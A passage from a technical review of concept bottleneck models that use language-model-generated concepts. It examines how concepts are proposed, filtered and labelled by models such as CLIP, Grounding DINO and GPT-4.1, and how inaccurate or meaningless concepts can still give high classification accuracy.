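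The selection matters mainly when training images are scarce. With one image per class, LaBo averaged 63.0% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 59.2% for a random choice of candidates. With all the training data, the figures were 85.7% and 85.1%. The language model's size made even less difference. On ImageNet with full data, concepts from the smallest version of GPT-3 gave 83.96% accuracy and concepts from the largest gave 83.97%. A head trained on enough labelled images can evidently reach high accuracy with almost any list, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a list is good.

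### Letting the data accept or reject a concept

Label-free CBM and LaBo both fix their candidates before training the model. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, instead have the language model revise a short list again and again. Their method, BC-LLM, works with about four to ten concepts, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. A language model has first described every training example in short phrases. The method then goes through the concepts in turn and tries to replace each one:

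1. It sets the concept aside and splits the training data at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, it finds the phrases that best predict the label once the remaining concepts have done their part. It shows these to the language model and asks for about ten candidate concepts.
3. The language model answers each candidate question for every example.
4. The method picks a candidate and decides, using the second half, whether it should replace the old concept.

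In the version with a single candidate, the probability of accepting the replacement is

min(1, p(y₂ | y₁, new list) ÷ p(y₂ | y₁, old list))

where y₁ and y₂ are the labels in the two halves. If the new list makes the second half's labels more probable, the method always accepts it. If it makes them only 0.3 times as probable, the method accepts it 30% of the time, which keeps the search from getting stuck on the first decent list.

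Splitting the data prevents two failures. If the language model sees no data, it proposes many irrelevant concepts and the search is slow. If it sees all the data and the method treats its proposals as already accounting for that data, the acceptance ratio is always 1, so the method accepts even bad proposals.

The search produces multiple lists of concepts, and the method averages the predictions made from them. The share of lists that contain a concept indicates the method's confidence in that concept. In a model of hospital readmissions, for example, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the lists and "substance dependence" in 6%.

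Feng and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, a search that has run long enough to settle will spend nearly all its time on the best list. They define the best list as the one that maximises

L(c) = max over θ of E[log p(Y | X, θ, c)]

which is the average log-probability of the correct label when the head has its best possible weights θ. The theorem holds even if the language model's initial beliefs are poor, and this is a real advance on a fixed list that nobody checks. It does assume that one list beats all others by a clear margin. It also assumes that, whatever the current list, the language model has at least some fixed chance of proposing a suitable concept from the best one. A concept that the language model would never think of therefore stays out of reach.

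The larger gap is that the theorem does not guarantee that the language model's answers mean what they appear to mean. Those answers supply the concept values in L(c), so the "best" concepts are the ones whose answers best predict the label. If the model recognises a species and answers "does it have a sharp beak?" from what it knows about that species, the answers would predict the label very well and the search would keep the question. The theorem also gives no measure of how close a short run comes to the limit, and the experiments used five rounds after a quick initial search. The percentages attached to concepts are exact only if the language model's proposals all fit one consistent set of prior beliefs, which Feng and colleagues say is at best approximately true.

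To test whether BC-LLM could find concepts known to be right, the team generated labels for hospital notes from five facts about each patient, such as smoking and unemployment, and did not tell the language model what it was predicting. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five true concepts, and it recovered more of them than the other methods did.

The bird experiments comprised 37 tasks, each requiring a model to tell apart the species in one family. BC-LLM averaged 68.0% accuracy, against 65.8% for a model built on the human-labelled attributes, though their uncertainty ranges overlap widely. A model that used 370 concepts from the label-free approach, with a language model answering the questions, reached 55.5%. Part of that gap may come from fitting 370 concepts to a few dozen photographs per species rather than from the concepts themselves.

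### Concepts that no photograph shows

Language models propose many concepts that an image cannot show, such as Srivastava and colleagues' "loud music". *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) mentions the taste of food and the behaviour of birds. In LaBo's bird model, one of the three concepts with the largest weights for the arctic tern is that it "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". For archery, one of the top three is to keep the bow and arrows somewhere safe and dry. LaBo's formula does not exclude such phrases because it tests only whether CLIP associates a phrase with few classes. CLIP learned from captions, in which arctic terns and Greenland may well occur together.

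To measure how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of about 100 highly weighted concepts from each of 11 datasets. On average, the workers marked 4.8% as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they did not know. The non-visual figure may be too low, since a worker who has never heard of the Nymphaeaceae family will report an unknown word instead of marking the concept non-visual.

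The workers also looked at ten photographs of the class that each concept was supposed to describe, and on average picked out only 24% as showing the concept, partly because the CIFAR images are blurry. Concepts chosen by LaBo's selection formula did only slightly better on this test than randomly selected ones, which scored 22.8%. They did worse when workers judged the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each concept. Workers agreed with CLIP on 14.1% of those images, compared with 22.5% for randomly selected concepts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the formula favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to recognise.

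Non-visual concepts do not necessarily hurt accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe GPT-3's knowledge of flowers as largely non-visual, yet their flower model classified 99.35% of test images correctly, compared with 99.45% for a classifier with no concepts. Debole and colleagues note that irrelevant and non-visual concepts can still affect the decisions of popular systems.

*Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts* (2025) reports that language models returned non-visual descriptions even when the prompt explicitly asked for visual ones. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show GPT-4o several varied photographs of each class as well as its name.

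### Concepts that restate the class

A concept that merely restates the class name explains nothing, and filters catch only the obvious cases. In the CIFAR-10 run, 10 of the 177 proposals were too close to a class name. On ImageNet, switching off the class-name filter left 291 more concepts in the model. Paraphrases still get through the filters. For distinguishing a hamper from a shopping basket, the five highest-scoring concepts in Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model included "a basket" and "a laundry basket". LaBo's string search missed "member of the nymphaeaceae family", which restates "water lily" in Latin and was one of the top concepts for that class.

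Including class names in the concepts is a fault, but it slightly raises accuracy. When Yang and colleagues let class names back into LaBo's concepts, accuracy rose on all five datasets they tried, by between 0.03 and 1.8 percentage points. Concepts drawn from human-written text also have this fault. Those taken from Wikipedia and the dictionary WordNet were closer to the class names than GPT-3's were, and crowd workers rated them as less factual.

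### Missing and mistaken concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues list missing concepts as one of four types of error in their ImageNet model. For instance, the model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider because its concept list had nothing to distinguish the two. Some distinctions, such as the fine patterns on two species of snake, are hard to put into words. The team suggests that automatic concept generation might work best alongside a human expert.

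In some systems a gap in the list also creates wrong training labels. Zhao and colleagues mark a concept as present in an image only if it is on the list for that image's class. If GPT-4o lists a red head for the woodpecker but not for the cardinal, every photograph of a cardinal gets the label "no red head", unless a later step that merges similar concepts corrects the label.

A language model can also describe the wrong thing. GPT-3 wrote about bishops when asked about "bishop of Llandaff", a flower, until Yang and colleagues added "flower" to the prompt. Other errors are subtler. Two of the top three concepts for the horned lark contradict each other on whether the horn on each side of its head is white or black. The top concept for the Barberton daisy is *Taraxacum officinale*, the scientific name of the dandelion.

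### Skin lesions

Yang and colleagues also built a model for HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic classes. The concept with the largest weight for dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, is "generally not painful", but pain isn't visible in a picture, which is all the model has. The concepts for melanoma are visible but barely distinguish it. The first is "dark brown or black in color", and the lists for ordinary moles and for other benign lesions contain nearly the same phrase, so it gives a doctor very little reason to suspect cancer. Neither fault is apparent from the model's accuracy, which is 81.4%, compared with 83.2% for a classifier without concepts.

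### Lists that change with the run

Oikarinen and colleagues generated their ImageNet list a second time with the same prompts and filters. The new list had 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and accuracy barely changed, from 71.95% to 71.89%. The explanations changed more. For one photograph, "wipes" and "toiletries" were among the main reasons both times but with different contributions, while other concepts appeared in only one of the two explanations.

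Both explanations could still be faithful, because each describes a different model, built from a different list. But this limits what a user can conclude from a chart of reasons, which describes one model built on one sample of GPT-3's output. The chart for another, equally accurate model may show other reasons for the same picture.

The choice of prompt also matters, because asking for things seen around an object adds the background to the list by design. The example in the prompt, as printed in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives a bar, a coaster and a person as things seen around a beer glass. A model that relies on such concepts may classify badly when the background changes, but its explanation can include the background.

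### A list written before anyone looked at the model

Better prompts and filters could reduce all of these faults, but they would not answer Gong and colleagues' objection that concept lists of this kind do not depend on the data or the model. GPT-3 describes each class as people would, before anyone has checked which features the photographs contain or which ones the image encoder can detect. If the photographs over-represent one subgroup, or the encoder is bad at colours or spatial relations, the list will not reflect that.

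This goes a little too far as a description of whole systems, because Label-free CBM's last two filters and LaBo's selection formula do use the training images. But these steps can only delete candidates, so if a network relies on something GPT-3 never mentioned, they can't add it to the list. BC-LLM can add concepts in response to the data, but the phrases that prompt it are also a language model's descriptions of the images.

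A plain CBM is trained to predict from the listed concepts, wherever the list came from, so it meets the use requirement. This does not guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after. The score called "generally not painful" enters the sum for dermatofibroma, but it cannot measure pain. Nor does it guarantee that the list covers everything the model uses, because leakage can bring in unlisted features, as in Mahinpei and colleagues' toy problem.

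The reply also applies only to the new model. Oikarinen and colleagues' bird CBM takes its features from a network already trained to recognise the 200 species. The concept layer re-expresses those features as concepts that GPT-3 proposed, and the resulting explanations are not reliable evidence of how the original network told the birds apart.

Filtering the list can hide a problem. Gong and colleagues have a language model rate candidate concepts and tell it to mark down shortcuts such as backgrounds. In their bird example, "white bellies" gets 8 out of 10 and "aquatic environment" gets 3. If the encoder responds strongly to water, deleting "aquatic environment" removes the name from the explanation, but the other concepts' scores may still reflect water. The rating can't show whether they do. Their main remedy is to extract the patterns the encoder has learned and then name them.

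### Common words against generated concepts

Given the faults of generated lists, a list that no language model wrote might do better. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) compared the two kinds of list on ImageNet in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their predefined list consisted of the 20,000 most common English words, minus the class names and their synonyms and broader categories.

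| Backbone | Accuracy with common words | Accuracy with generated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Swinv2-Base | 82.60% | 80.34% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 82.80% | 80.24% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 86.40% | 84.03% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.30% | 76.37% |

The common words gave two to three points higher accuracy every time. Sammani and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that generated lists introduce spurious correlations and invented associations. But their comparison measures accuracy, not faithfulness, and the design of their system suggests another explanation for the difference.

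They do not train the head. The weight of a concept for a class is simply the similarity between the two names in a text encoder. With f for the image's features, C for the matrix of concept names and U for the matrix of class names, the class scores are

f × CᵀC × Uᵀ

If CᵀC were the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, the concepts would cancel out and leave the original classifier. A list can therefore score well because its words are spread evenly through the encoder's space, regardless of what they mean. This may give twenty thousand assorted words an advantage over a list of phrases that all describe ImageNet's objects. The source of the list mattered much less with a trained head. On ImageNet, LaBo reached 83.97% with GPT-3's concepts, 84.07% with Wikipedia's and 83.93% with WordNet's.

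The common words also produced some odd explanations. For "drake", a male duck, the concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associated the word more strongly with the musician than with the bird. Sammani and colleagues found that such mistakes made up only about 0.01% of the prediction score, and that they were considerably less severe with the list Oikarinen and colleagues had generated for ImageNet, even though that list gave lower accuracy.

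## How the proposed concepts are scored without human labels

A CBM needs a score for each concept in each image. In the original design, people labelled the images. Concepts generated by a language model come without human labels, so a second model, here called the labeller, labels the images instead. Designers either use its output directly as the concept score or train the concept layer on it as a surrogate label. Whether "red beak" in an explanation refers to red beaks therefore depends largely on the labeller and on how the designers use it.

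### Similarities, boxes and answers

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Its training placed matching images and captions close together in a shared space, so the angle between an image and a phrase indicates how well they match:

score for concept k = cos(image vector, text vector of concept k)

LaBo uses CLIP's similarity between an image and each concept phrase as its concept scores, so it has no concept layer to train, but it must run CLIP on every new image. Label-free CBM needs CLIP only during training, and the finished model can take its features from a different network. It trains a concept layer so that each concept's scores follow a pattern across the training images similar to CLIP's. The comparison cubes the standardised scores, so the images that best match the phrase count most.

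A similarity score has no natural cut-off between "present" and "absent", and it describes the image as a whole, so a red bird with a black beak may match "red beak" quite well. Srivastava and colleagues add that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in somewhat separate regions of the shared space, and they say this separation lets unintended information into the scores.

Their own system, VLG-CBM, replaces similarities with detections. It uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes an image and a list of phrases and returns boxes around the matching regions, each with a confidence value. The pipeline works as follows:

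1. A language model lists candidate concepts for each class, using the prompts from Label-free CBM.
2. Grounding DINO searches each training image for the concepts on the list of that image's class.
3. The system discards boxes below a confidence threshold. A concept with at least one remaining box gets the label 1 for that image, and every other concept gets 0.
4. The system deletes any concept that has no box in any training image.
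5. The concept layer learns to predict these labels from the features of a backbone. Some of the training images are crops of a single box, labelled with that box's concept alone, which discourages the layer from relying on the rest of the photograph.
6. A sparse head learns the classes from the standardised concept scores.

The fourth step should remove concepts that no photograph can show, but it doesn't always. Debole and colleagues found "a loud caw", "a loud, melodious song" and "a trackpad or mouse" in VLG-CBM's filtered list for birds. The filter keeps a concept only if the detector draws a sufficiently confident box for it, so the detector must have drawn one for "a loud caw".

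A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can also answer a direct question such as "Is there a red beak in this image?" The surrogate label is then the answer or the probability that the model assigns to "yes". Answers from a large model are expensive, so designers try to reduce the cost. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to label at most about 1,000 images per concept, showing it 25 images at a time in a grid. This cost about 14 cents per concept, or roughly $370 for the 2,648 concepts in the paper's ImageNet model.

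### The same expert concepts with different labellers

Debole and colleagues gave every system the experts' concepts, so their results isolate the effect of the labeller. They used three datasets:

- Shapes3D contains computer renderings of an object in a room. Its 42 concepts cover the object's shape and size and the colours of the object, wall and floor. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
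- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair". The task is to predict the person's gender.
- CUB is the bird collection that Koh and colleagues used.

The labellers were CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal language model. In the table, precision is the share of the labeller's "present" labels that match the human annotation, and recall is the share of the human "present" labels that the labeller reproduced. Both are averages over concepts.

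| Labeller | Shapes3D precision / recall | CelebA precision / recall | CUB precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results are on Shapes3D, which has the simplest pictures. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on mixing in a few expert labels, reports that 14% of the concept labels in Shapes3D are positive. A labeller that answered at random would therefore have a precision of about 0.14, and LLaVA-Phi3 did no better. The model's training data must have included red floors and cubes, but Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial renderings look too unlike the photographs these models learned from.

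CLIP produces similarities, not yes-or-no labels, so the team trained a separate classifier for each concept on CLIP's image vectors. Training a classifier requires labels, so CLIP's figures in the table do not show how well it would do alone. On CelebA, some of the disagreement may also come from the annotators, because concepts such as "attractive", "big nose" and "young" have no fixed standard.

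### Accurate predictions from inaccurate concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained complete models and compared them with a CBM trained on the human annotations. They measured the predictions with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. On CelebA, every model scored at least 0.95, including the one trained on human labels, so comparing accuracy would not reveal any problem with the surrogate labels.

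For the concepts, the team reported AUC(C), which they define as the area under the ROC curve, averaged over concepts. This is the AUC described earlier, for which 0.5 is chance. Many of their values are well below 0.5, which taken literally would mean that most of these systems rank images worse than chance. The 2026 follow-up reports different ROC areas for the same systems on the same datasets.

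| Dataset | Model | Label F1 (2025) | AUC(C) (2025) | ROC area (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| CelebA | CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
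| CUB | CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Rescaling does not reconcile the two columns. A common variant rescales the area under the ROC curve so that chance becomes 0, but this would turn the 0.45 for Label-free CBM on birds into −0.10, while the 2025 value is 0.25. The older numbers look more like areas under a precision-recall curve, for which chance equals the share of positive labels (14% for Shapes3D, 22% for CelebA and 20% for CUB). If so, an AUC(C) of 0.38 on CelebA is better than chance but far below the 0.75 achieved with human labels.

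On either scale, the systems can predict well even when their concepts match human labels poorly. On CelebA, the three systems' concepts had ROC areas between 0.62 and 0.68, compared with 0.93 for the CBM with human labels, yet the systems predicted gender slightly better than that CBM did. Label-free CBM ranked bird photographs by their attributes a little worse than chance, yet it identified the species almost as well as the model trained on human labels. Only LaBo and VLG-CBM on Shapes3D, and LaBo on birds, predicted far worse than the CBM with human labels. Debole and colleagues attribute LaBo's result on birds to its lack of a backbone already trained on the bird species.

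The 2026 paper adds a dataset of skin lesions whose concepts are seven types of lesion. LaBo and Label-free CBM had ROC areas of 0.57 and 0.56 for these concepts, and VLG-CBM had 0.50, which is chance level. Debole and colleagues chose this dataset as a hard case because CLIP's image vectors separate such lesions poorly.

If the concept scores are wrong and the predictions are right, the scores must carry other information about the label. To estimate how much, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the label. They train one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, then repeat this, adding one concept at a time. They measure leakage as the average advantage of the classifier trained on scores, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. On CelebA, leakage was 0.41 for the CBM with human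 labels, 0.42 for LaBo, 0.53 for Label-free CBM, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 for a model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers.

The last figure may be due to the prompt for LLaVA-Phi3, which named the image's class before asking about a concept such as a moustache. On CelebA the class is the person's gender, so gender can influence every answer. A concept layer trained on those answers then learns to predict gender for all 39 concepts.

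On birds, all the systems with surrogate labels had leakage of at most 0.02, but this is limited evidence that they leak little. The 112 bird attributes come from Koh and colleagues' majority vote, which gave all photographs of a species the same labels. With enough attributes, the true values nearly identify the species, so the models' scores can predict it only a little better, and measured leakage stays near zero.

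### Which labelling errors cancel out

Wrong labels can still produce a correct concept layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when this happens for a frozen backbone and a linear concept layer trained with a standard loss, such as squared error for graded labels or cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels.

For one image and one concept, let zⱼ be the backbone's feature number j, ĉ the layer's prediction, c the true value and c̃ the surrogate label. With either loss, a small change in the weight on zⱼ changes the loss at a rate proportional to (ĉ − label) × zⱼ. Training on surrogate labels reaches its optimum when the average of this quantity is zero for every feature:

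E[(ĉ − c̃) zⱼ] = 0

The same weights would also be optimal for the true labels if the equation held with c in place of c̃. To check this, add and subtract c̃:

E[(ĉ − c) zⱼ] = E[(ĉ − c̃) zⱼ] + E[(c̃ − c) zⱼ]

The first term on the right is zero because training has finished. What remains is the average product of the labelling error and the feature. Written for all concepts and features at once, this is the paper's gradient formula:

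∇J* ∝ E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) ⊗ f(x)]

Here J* is the loss measured against the true labels c*, f(x) stands for the features, and ⊗ multiplies every concept's error by every feature. The loss is convex, so a gradient of zero means no other weights would fit the true labels better. The gradient is zero if the labels are correct, or if the errors are unrelated, on average, to every feature the backbone detects.

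The paper's example of a harmful error is a labeller that marks a boat whenever it detects the texture of water. Suppose 40 of 100 photographs show water and 10 of those also show a boat. The labeller marks all 40 as boats, so its error is +1 on the 30 without one. For a feature that equals 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise, the average product of the error and the feature is 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30. A lower weight on water would make the "boat" score more accurate, but training on these labels does not lower it. The layer learns to detect water under the name "boat" and still agrees perfectly with its training labels.

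Now suppose the labels are graded and each is too high or too low by 0.2, with equal probability, whatever the photograph shows. The errors average out to zero both among the photographs with water and among those without. With enough photographs, the layer learns the same weights it would from perfect labels.

Flipping yes-or-no labels at random is slightly different because the errors depend on whether the photograph has a boat, so the gradient is not exactly zero. If a quarter of the labels flip, the expected label drops from 1 to 0.75 for a photograph with a boat and rises from 0 to 0.25 for one without. The layer becomes less confident, but 0.75 and 0.25 are still on the correct sides of 0.5, so the score can still be read as yes or no.

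The result compares the layer only with the best linear layer on the same features, so correct labels will not help if the backbone's features do not encode boats. It also assumes a standard loss, and the cubed comparison in the original Label-free CBM is not one.

### Testing the scores with the correct rule

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the prediction on Elements, the set of synthetic shapes from their oracle-head experiment. Each image shows one object with a colour, a shape and a texture, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. This time they trained the concept layers on several kinds of surrogate labels, and again compared each model's trained head with the oracle head, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

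DINOv3 is a newer vision model, used the same way as CLIP. The table's second column gives the layer's agreement with the labels it learned from, and the third gives its agreement with the truth.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with training labels | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% random noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
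| DINOv3 (Label-free CBM) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The layer trained on randomly corrupted labels learned the true concepts, so it matched only the 75% of its labels that were correct. VLG-CBM's layer matched its own labels about as often. Its trained head classified every image correctly, but with the oracle head, accuracy fell to 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. The trained head was equally accurate with both layers, even though the two sets of labels had affected the concepts very differently.

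VLG-CBM can have a concept accuracy of 0.85 but an oracle accuracy of only 0.04 because most concepts are absent from any one image. Suppose the 36 classes combine four colours, three shapes and three textures, which makes ten concepts. Each image has exactly three of them, so a layer that always predicts "absent" has an accuracy of 0.70 without detecting anything. At an accuracy of 0.85, the layer makes an average of 1.5 errors per image. If all of these errors are missed concepts, it misses half of the concepts present. The oracle head needs the colour, shape and texture to identify the class, so one missing attribute can be enough to make it choose the wrong one. This fits the paper's observation that Grounding DINO rarely reported these concepts as present, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly.

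The models trained with CLIP and DINOv3 show the opposite pattern, with low concept accuracy but a much better oracle result. A likely reason is that concept accuracy depends on the cut-off between "present" and "absent", while the oracle head mostly needs the right colour to score higher than the other colours. If all the scores are too high, many absent concepts count as present, but the order of the scores can still be correct, so neither number is enough on its own to judge their quality.

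The paper also compares each learned concept's direction in feature space with the direction learned from true labels, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Among the models with surrogate labels, this similarity does not separate good layers from bad ones. It is 0.02 both for the layer trained on random noise, which passed the oracle test, and for VLG-CBM, which failed it. If the features vary along only a few of their many dimensions, two very different directions can give nearly the same scores on actual images, so a low cosine does not prove that a concept is wrong.

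Schmalwasser and colleagues found partial support for the theory when they correlated each labeller's errors with the backbone's features. Many correlations were significant for CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, but essentially none were for errors made by randomly flipping labels. The same pattern held on CUB for the first 50 bird attributes, so the problem is not confined to synthetic shapes.

The average strength of the errors' correlation is a poor guide to choosing a labeller. On Elements it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so the paper prefers Grounding DINO by this criterion. The oracle head ranked the three in the reverse order. The size of the errors and the concepts they affect also matter. Computing any of these quantities requires true concept labels, which designers of such systems usually lack.

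Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to the geometric shapes on white backgrounds. The 4% figure therefore shows how completely a trained head can hide a labeller's failure, but it does not estimate how well VLG-CBM works on photographs.

### Labels that depend on the class

In VLG-CBM, the detector looks only for the concepts listed for the image's own class, as described in the second step of the pipeline. This saves a great deal of computation and stops the detector from finding implausible concepts, but it also makes each concept's label depend on the answer the model is supposed to predict. This further problem comes from the procedure and would remain even on photographs.

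Suppose a language model lists "red beak" for the northern cardinal but describes the Caspian tern, which also has a bright red beak, by its black cap and large size. Suppose also that the detector makes no mistakes.

| Species | Photographs | Red beak visible | "Red beak" on the species' list | Labelled "red beak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cardinal | 10 | 8 | yes | 8 |
| Caspian tern | 10 | 9 | no | 0 |
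| Blue jay | 10 | 0 | no | 0 |

Of the 17 photographs that show a red beak, 8 are of cardinals, so a true "red beak" label would not identify the species, whereas the surrogate label does because it appears only on cardinals. To reproduce the surrogate labels, the concept layer has to give the eight cardinals a high score and the other nine red-beaked birds a low one. Beak colour cannot separate the two groups, so the layer has to use something else, such as the cardinal's crest or body colour, and its "red beak" score comes to indicate "cardinal". As a result, the finished model may include "NOT red beak" in its explanation for a photograph of a tern with a bright red beak.

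In the gradient formula, the labelling error is −1 on nine of the 30 photographs, all of which show terns. For a feature that equals 1 for terns and 0 for other birds, the average product of error and feature is −0.30. This error is as systematic as the one made by the labeller that confuses boats with water, but it arises from questions that were never asked, since every answer the labeller gives here is correct. The effect is weaker for a concept on the lists of many species, because its label then no longer identifies a single species.

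De Santis and colleagues tested how well such a code works when the concepts have no meaning. They took VLG-CBM's bird model and replaced every concept with a random word preceded by "bird", as in "bird pizza". The prefix made the detector more likely to find something. They left the number of concepts, the assignment of concepts to species, and the original labelling code unchanged.

The model with random words came close to an ordinary network's accuracy of 76.67% while using only one or two concepts per prediction. De Santis and colleagues counted the fewest concepts that made up 95% of the total size of the contributions, and averaged this number over images and classes. The real concepts gave about the same accuracy, so in this set-up the names made no visible difference to the predictions.

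The team then had the detector look for every concept in every image. Accuracy fell substantially for both random and real concepts, with real concepts doing slightly better when the model could use only a few. With five contributing concepts, real concepts reached 69.12% accuracy. Random words still predicted far better than chance, so meaningless concepts can be useful even without class-dependent labels. But the drop indicates how much of the original accuracy depended on class-dependent labels. De Santis and colleagues left the original VLG-CBM out of their main comparison because they regarded it as effectively a black box.

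After the change, the detector's labels no longer followed the species, and the concept layer could barely reproduce them. On test images, the layer's scores had an average ROC area of 62% against those labels, and below 46% for the worst tenth of the concepts. This comparison uses no human labels, so it measures whether the layer agrees with the detector, not whether the labels are correct.

Given these results, VLG-CBM's good coverage doesn't show that its concepts are named correctly. A model whose concepts are codes for species would also have good coverage, because one or two of them are enough to identify a bird. Its explanations would be short and account for nearly the whole decision, but the concept names in them would be wrong.

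The high scores that Grounding DINO and VLG-CBM received on CUB in Debole and colleagues' study are also hard to interpret, because the attribute labels are the same for a whole species and a model can match them by recognising the species. If the detector searched only for the attributes that belong to each species, a precision near 0.97 would be almost guaranteed. An ROC area of 0.91 on these labels therefore does not rule out concepts that encode the species instead of the attributes they name.

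### What stronger labellers change

Most of this evidence concerns labellers that are old or small by the standards of late 2026. CLIP dates from 2021, and Debole and colleagues chose LLaVA-Phi3 to balance performance and cost. They say larger models might label better, but designers of CBMs seldom use them because of the expense. The strongest labeller in any of these studies was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. None of the studies tested a leading model released in 2026, so current models may have different error rates.

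De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with the human labels for 293 bird attributes, using 25 photographs for each. It agreed with them 65.9% of the time when it had only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when it also saw 25 example photographs. Showing it one photograph at a time instead of a grid raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have raised the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Individual crowd workers without expertise had made the human labels, so 100% agreement was never possible, and the gains from better prompting are more informative than the absolute percentages.

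The team also checked whether GPT-4.1 made one kind of systematic error, picking up the wrong feature from the examples. They replaced 5 of the 25 example photographs with photographs of birds that lacked the attribute but shared some other one. GPT-4.1 wrongly reported the attribute in 23.2% of new photographs with the misleading feature and in 19.8% of other photographs without the attribute. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test had only one new photograph with the misleading feature for each of the 293 attributes and could have missed a modest effect.

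A weaker labeller can make a model's concept scores worse with little effect on its classification accuracy. De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, a large open-weight model, for both naming and labelling the concepts. The bird model's accuracy, averaged across several levels of sparsity, only fell from 74.18% to 74.02%, but the area under the ROC curve for its concept scores, measured against each labeller's own labels, fell from 90.0% to 74.5%. On ImageNet, the concept scores worsened by a similar amount, and average accuracy also fell, from 73.64% to 68.76%.

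Better models should make fewer mistakes, and the gradient formula implies that the concept layer then has fewer opportunities for error. But better models may also introduce a different error. A model that recognises a cardinal can report a red beak because cardinals have red beaks, without finding one in the photograph, and a model with more knowledge of birds can do this more often.

Even a perfect detector gives wrong labels if it isn't asked about every concept in every image. The detector in the table of cardinals and terns made no errors, but all nine terns with red beaks were still labeled "absent" because it was not asked about red beaks in tern images. De Santis and colleagues estimate that checking every ImageNet image for every concept with Grounding DINO would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor, and a large multimodal model would need more computation. Researchers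 will therefore still have a reason to ask only about each class's own concepts.

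## Why meaningless concepts can predict as well as meaningful ones

The random words that De Santis and colleagues put into VLG-CBM, such as "bird pizza", predicted species well partly because of how that system labels its training images. Meaningless concepts can also predict well without any labels. If a bottleneck has enough scores, a linear head can rebuild the backbone's features from them, whatever the scores are called. Researchers described the effect in 2023 and proved a version of it in 2024.

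### Random words in place of concepts

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that later papers call LM4CV. It compared bird attributes written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the whole English vocabulary. In both cases, CLIP scored each phrase by its similarity to the photograph, and a trained linear head used the scores to choose among the 200 species. With 512 phrases, the random phrases did as well as GPT-3's attributes. With 256 they were not much worse, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply.

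The version of CLIP in this experiment describes an image with 512 numbers. Yan and colleagues suggested that the text vectors of random words are nearly perpendicular, so 512 of them preserve everything in the image vector. They also tried similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These lost information when there were many of them, but did better than random words when there were few. Meaning therefore made a difference when the model had few scores to work with.

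Another comparison in the paper shows that accuracy depends little on correct concept values. A head trained on human labels for 312 bird attributes identified 47.38% of the test birds, while one trained on CLIP's similarities for the same attributes identified 52.60%. Yan and colleagues explain the difference by noise in the human labels, but leakage into the continuous similarities could also explain it.

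### Random words without a bottleneck

A similar result from the same year has a different cause. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, studied zero-shot classification, in which CLIP compares an image with a phrase for each class and nobody trains a head. An earlier method had improved on plain class names by adding descriptions from GPT-3, such as "waffle, which has a round shape". The score for a class is the average similarity over its descriptions:

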